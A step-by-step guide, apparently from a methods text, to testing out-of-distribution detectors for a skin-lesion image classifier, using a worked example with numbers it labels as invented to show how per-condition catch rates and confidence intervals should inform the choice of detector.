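1. Fix the alarm budget, which is the highest false alarm rate that staff can handle. Write this limit down before anyone sees a test result, along with the smallest acceptable share of errors caught in each condition.
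2. Split the images by site and time. Set the threshold with pictures that some clinics took in the first half of the year, and test it on pictures that other clinics took in the second half. Keep all pictures of a patient on the same side.
3. Collect the conditions that matter, such as new cameras, artifacts and new diseases. Check that the classifier didn't train on those diseases, and have a dermatologist remove any known disease from that set.
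4. Run the simplest baseline, the classifier's top probability, on the same images and with the same alarm budget. Choose the settings of every detector from ID images alone.
5. For each condition, report the false alarm rate and the number of classifier errors caught, with a 95% confidence interval.
6. Repeat the test when the classifier, the cameras or the reference set change.

To illustrate step 5, suppose the test compares a distance score with the top probability, and each threshold flags 2% of the calibration images. The numbers in this table are invented.

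| Condition | Errors | Caught by distance | Caught by top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar lesions at new clinics | 100 | 12 (7–20%) | 30 (22–40%) |
| Known lesions, new camera | 60 | 33 (42–67%) | 27 (33–58%) |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 40 | 10 (14–40%) | 12 (18–45%) |
| Pictures that don't show skin | 200 | 196 (95–99%) | 120 (53–67%) |
| All | 400 | 251 | 189 |

Overall, the distance score catches 63% of the errors and the simpler top-probability baseline catches 47%. But half of the errors come from pictures that don't show skin, which a nurse could recognize at a glance. Of the other 200 errors, the distance score catches 55 and the baseline 69. A clinic that rarely receives non-skin pictures would gain nothing from the more complicated distance score.

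The intervals also show that 40 carcinomas are too few to tell whether a detector that catches 12 is better than one that catches 10. The clinic needs about 100 errors to estimate the share a detector catches to within 10 percentage points. For a new disease that means 100 pictures, since the classifier gets every one wrong, but for familiar lesions with an error rate of 5% it means about 2,000 pictures with confirmed diagnoses. The clinic can get more out of a small sample by looking at the images on which the two detectors disagree, because the others don't affect which one scores higher.

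A small sample can still be enough to answer some questions. If the clinic had required in step 1 that a detector catch at least half of the carcinomas, both detectors would fail, because the upper ends of their intervals are below 50%.
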